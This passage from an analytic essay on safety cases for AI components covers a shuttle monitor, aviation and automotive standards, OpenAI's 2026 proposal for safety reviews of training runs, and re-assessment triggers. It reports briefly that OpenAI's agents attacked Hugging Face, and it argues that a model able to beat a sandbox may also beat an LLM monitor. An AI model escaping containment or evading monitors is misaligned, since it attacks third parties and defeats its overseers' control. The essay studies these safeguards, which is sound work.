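Kroll and Berzins recommend a design in which the larger system detects the AI component's failures and has a backup that solves the problem in another way. The safety assessment should then include one safety case for the fault detection and another for the backup. Where people provide the backup, assessors should check their training, whether the interface shows them what is going wrong, and whether false alarms are rare enough that these operators will not routinely ignore the system. Kroll and Berzins hypothesize that existing system-safety methods are suitable for this task, but others still have to test that hypothesis.

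Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that nobody understands the inner workings of learned components well enough to claim that they are free of faults, and that testing alone cannot support claims that they very rarely fail. They would therefore surround such components with simpler guards. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

There is still a good case for assessing the component. On a public road, the guard itself usually depends on learned perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers must then assess the learned parts too. They suggest giving a guard that uses some AI a simpler guard of its own, and so on until the last guard is conventional software. Even on the factory site, the shuttle's bound is proportional to the controller's failure rate. If the controller failed on one demand in ten, the same monitor would support only a claim of 1 in 1,000.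 It would also stop the shuttle so often that staff might switch the monitor off.

### What standards accept

Standards for learned components are recent. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and made a first proposal for formal specifications in November 2025. The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. Developers have to define the operating conditions, manage the training data, and verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. They can use tests and formal methods as evidence. If developers cannot explain the learned part well enough, the paper provides for monitoring it, with a conventional backup.

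For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements the existing safety standards. It calls for an assurance argument (a safety case for the AI part) supported by evidence about the data, by virtual and physical tests, and by monitoring after release. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a step short of a full international standard.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the robustness standard that reserves the word "proving" for formal analysis, explains how to apply formal methods to neural networks. It is much narrower than the other two standards because it addresses only robustness, and a network can be robust to small changes in an input but still give the wrong output for the original input. A developer could use a proof of robustness in a safety case under ISO/PAS 8800, but would still have to argue that the proved property makes the vehicle safer.

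### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes using them earlier, during training. The company believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

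The documentation would cover the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), its containment and its live monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the measures include reviewing training data, attacking the sandbox to find gaps, and tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested. The guidelines apply only to this type of training, not to deployment inside or outside the company.

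In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) describes how OpenAI would review a case. Someone other than the case's author looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report that the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

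The dissenting report is a sensible safeguard, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which also wrote the guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form an outside body by early 2027 to set safety standards. thezvi thinks the OpenAI proposal may be insufficient but is far better than current practice.

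By November, OpenAI had put some of this into effect. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now uses several layers of protection. Several layers are better than one, but Littlewood and Rushby's calculation does not apply to them. Neither a complex sandbox nor a monitor based on a language model is simple enough to be possibly perfect, and a model that can defeat one may well be able to defeat the other.

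### Whether people can use the results

The best evidence on usability comes from conventional engineering. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, studied automotive engineers at Bosch. The study concerned requirements that engineers divide among components. Suppose a braking system must respond within 0.5 seconds, and its sensor unit and brake unit, which work one after the other, must each respond within 0.3 seconds. Both units can meet their limits while the system takes 0.6 seconds. A program called a model checker can find such inconsistencies, but it reports them as a logical formula and a list of states with the value of every variable.

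In a survey, 41 engineers found formal notation hard to understand and had difficulty finding inconsistent requirements and interpreting verification results. Most still thought that formal verification could make systems safer, and they were interested in using it.

In a separate experiment, 13 engineers who already knew formal methods worked with both the raw output and a new explanation of it. The explanation named the components and requirements at fault, used wording closer to ordinary language, and highlighted the relevant variables. Before and after seeing it, the engineers answered questions about how well and how quickly they understood the problem, how confident they were, and whether the method was useful for real projects. Most found the explanation easier and quicker to understand than the raw output, and they understood the inconsistencies well.

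This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, and the researchers were testing their own method. All the participants worked for Bosch, and none of the results concerned a neural network. The study also did not test whether managers make better release decisions after reading a verification result. If engineers find a counterexample hard to interpret, a manager probably needs even more help to interpret a result such as "proved for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255".

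Kroll and Berzins report that nobody knows how much auditing AI systems, or publishing the results, changes those systems. Nor had anyone shown that better documentation makes AI systems safer. Documents can be wrong, out of date or unread. An assessor can at least give the decision-maker the shuttle's table of claims and assumptions and ask which assumption, if it failed, would make them stop the service. If the decision-maker cannot answer, the case is not yet usable, even if every entry in the table is correct.

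### What to redo after a change

A well-organised safety case shows which evidence a change affects. For the shuttle, the main cases are these:

| Change | What to redo | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in the controller | The 3,000 runs; the tests of the whole shuttle | The proof and the code analysis of the monitor |
| New code, compiler or chip for the monitor | The code analysis; the trials in which it overrules the controller | The proof of the rule |
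| New brakes or radar | The measurements; the radar trials; any simulated runs that used the old values | The code analysis; the proof, if the new parts meet its assumptions |
| New route, season or speed limit | The simulated runs; a check of every assumption in the proof | The code analysis |

This design suits developers who retrain the controller often, since new weights do not require a new proof.

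A change in conditions is easier to overlook because nobody has to install anything. At 10 metres per second, the shuttle needs 15 metres to stop if its brakes perform as assumed. The monitor brakes when an obstacle is 20 metres away, which leaves room for a person walking towards the shuttle. In autumn, wet leaves might reduce the shuttle's deceleration to 3 metres per second squared. It would then need about 21.7 metres to stop and would hit even a stationary pallet. The company has to measure the brakes again before the leaves fall, and then lower the speed limit or increase the distance at which the monitor brakes.

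Developers of general-purpose models need similar triggers. OpenAI's September guidelines include a plan to pause every affected training run when a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate a safety case. For deployed models, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. These triggers matter more than the six-month schedule because a product's software may change every week.

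The shuttle's monitor can also help show when the case has gone out of date. Each time the monitor brakes, engineers can replay the event in the simulator without the monitor and check whether the controller would have stopped in time. They can use these replays to estimate the controller's failure rate in real use, usually without anyone being hurt. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of five or more failures in 1,000 demands would be less than 1 in 200. A company that finds five or more should stop relying on its simulated figure and find out what has changed on the site.
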